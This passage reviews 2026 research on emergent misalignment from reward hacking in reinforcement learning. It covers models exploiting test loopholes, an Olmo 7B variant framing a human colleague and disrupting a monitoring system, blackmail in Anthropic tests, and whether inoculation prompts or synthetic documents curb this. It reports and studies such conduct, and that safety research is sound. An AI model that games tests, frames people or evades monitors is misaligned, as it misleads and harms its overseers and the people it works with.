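In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce Anthropic's result with open models. They gave each model programming problems with three loopholes in the tests, and told it about the loopholes either in the prompt or through 70,000 synthetic documents. Most of the models learned to cheat, but other kinds of misbehavior appeared inconsistently. One version of Olmo 7B, a small open model, framed a human colleague for misconduct in 65% of trials, when doing so would increase its influence, but tried to disrupt a monitoring system in only 4%.

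Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, using prompts that described the loopholes, and ran each condition four or five times. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never did. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the wider misalignment, although Golechha and colleagues had seen no measurable benefit from this in their models.

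Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the model the same message beforehand, with about 56,000 documents that described cheating as useful to developers. The model then spoke well of cheating, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment score was between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. The model's statements about cheating were therefore a poor guide to its behavior after more training.

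Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no wider misalignment. Their two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, cheated in new settings as well as familiar ones, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. But both scored about zero on the same kinds of sabotage and deception tests, apart from one that Kimi had sometimes failed before training. Warning them during training that cheating was evil didn't change this. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a set of tricks rather than a general character.

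Golechha's and Jose's teams told their models about the loopholes, while Yudelson and Ivanov left theirs to discover them, and this difference may matter a great deal. Reading about "reward hacking" may lead a model to associate the separate tricks with a single trait that has a bad reputation. The choice of model may matter too, since GPT-OSS 120b showed little wider misalignment in Golechha's prompted runs either.

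The general tendency to cheat carries over more reliably, and it can begin before any verifier is involved. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), about 1.2% of the examples a model first learned from were cheating solutions. Later training with a flawed check made the model cheat more, until the measured reward was rising while the true reward collapsed. The model then also cheated on other coding benchmarks.

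There is less evidence on whether honest success carries over to a model's other behaviour. In Jose and Stastny's control runs, with the loopholes closed, the model didn't develop the misalignment seen in the cheating runs. Closing loopholes prevents one kind of damage, but that doesn't mean it makes a model more trustworthy. In Golechha's experiments, Olmo 7B drifted slightly towards misalignment even when trained without loopholes. Anthropic's models stopped resorting to things like blackmail in tests, which Leike credits to training data made for that purpose.

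Shen's experiment is the most encouraging. The model trained with a penalty for exceeding resource limits also behaved better on 32 new tasks with a different kind of rule, in which approvals and evidence could expire partway through. It finished without a violation 89.1% of the time, compared with 53.1% for a model trained on the task reward alone, and both models did all the work. The new tasks still stated their rules in the prompt, and a program could check every rule, so the result doesn't cover the cases where people would most need good behavior to carry over.
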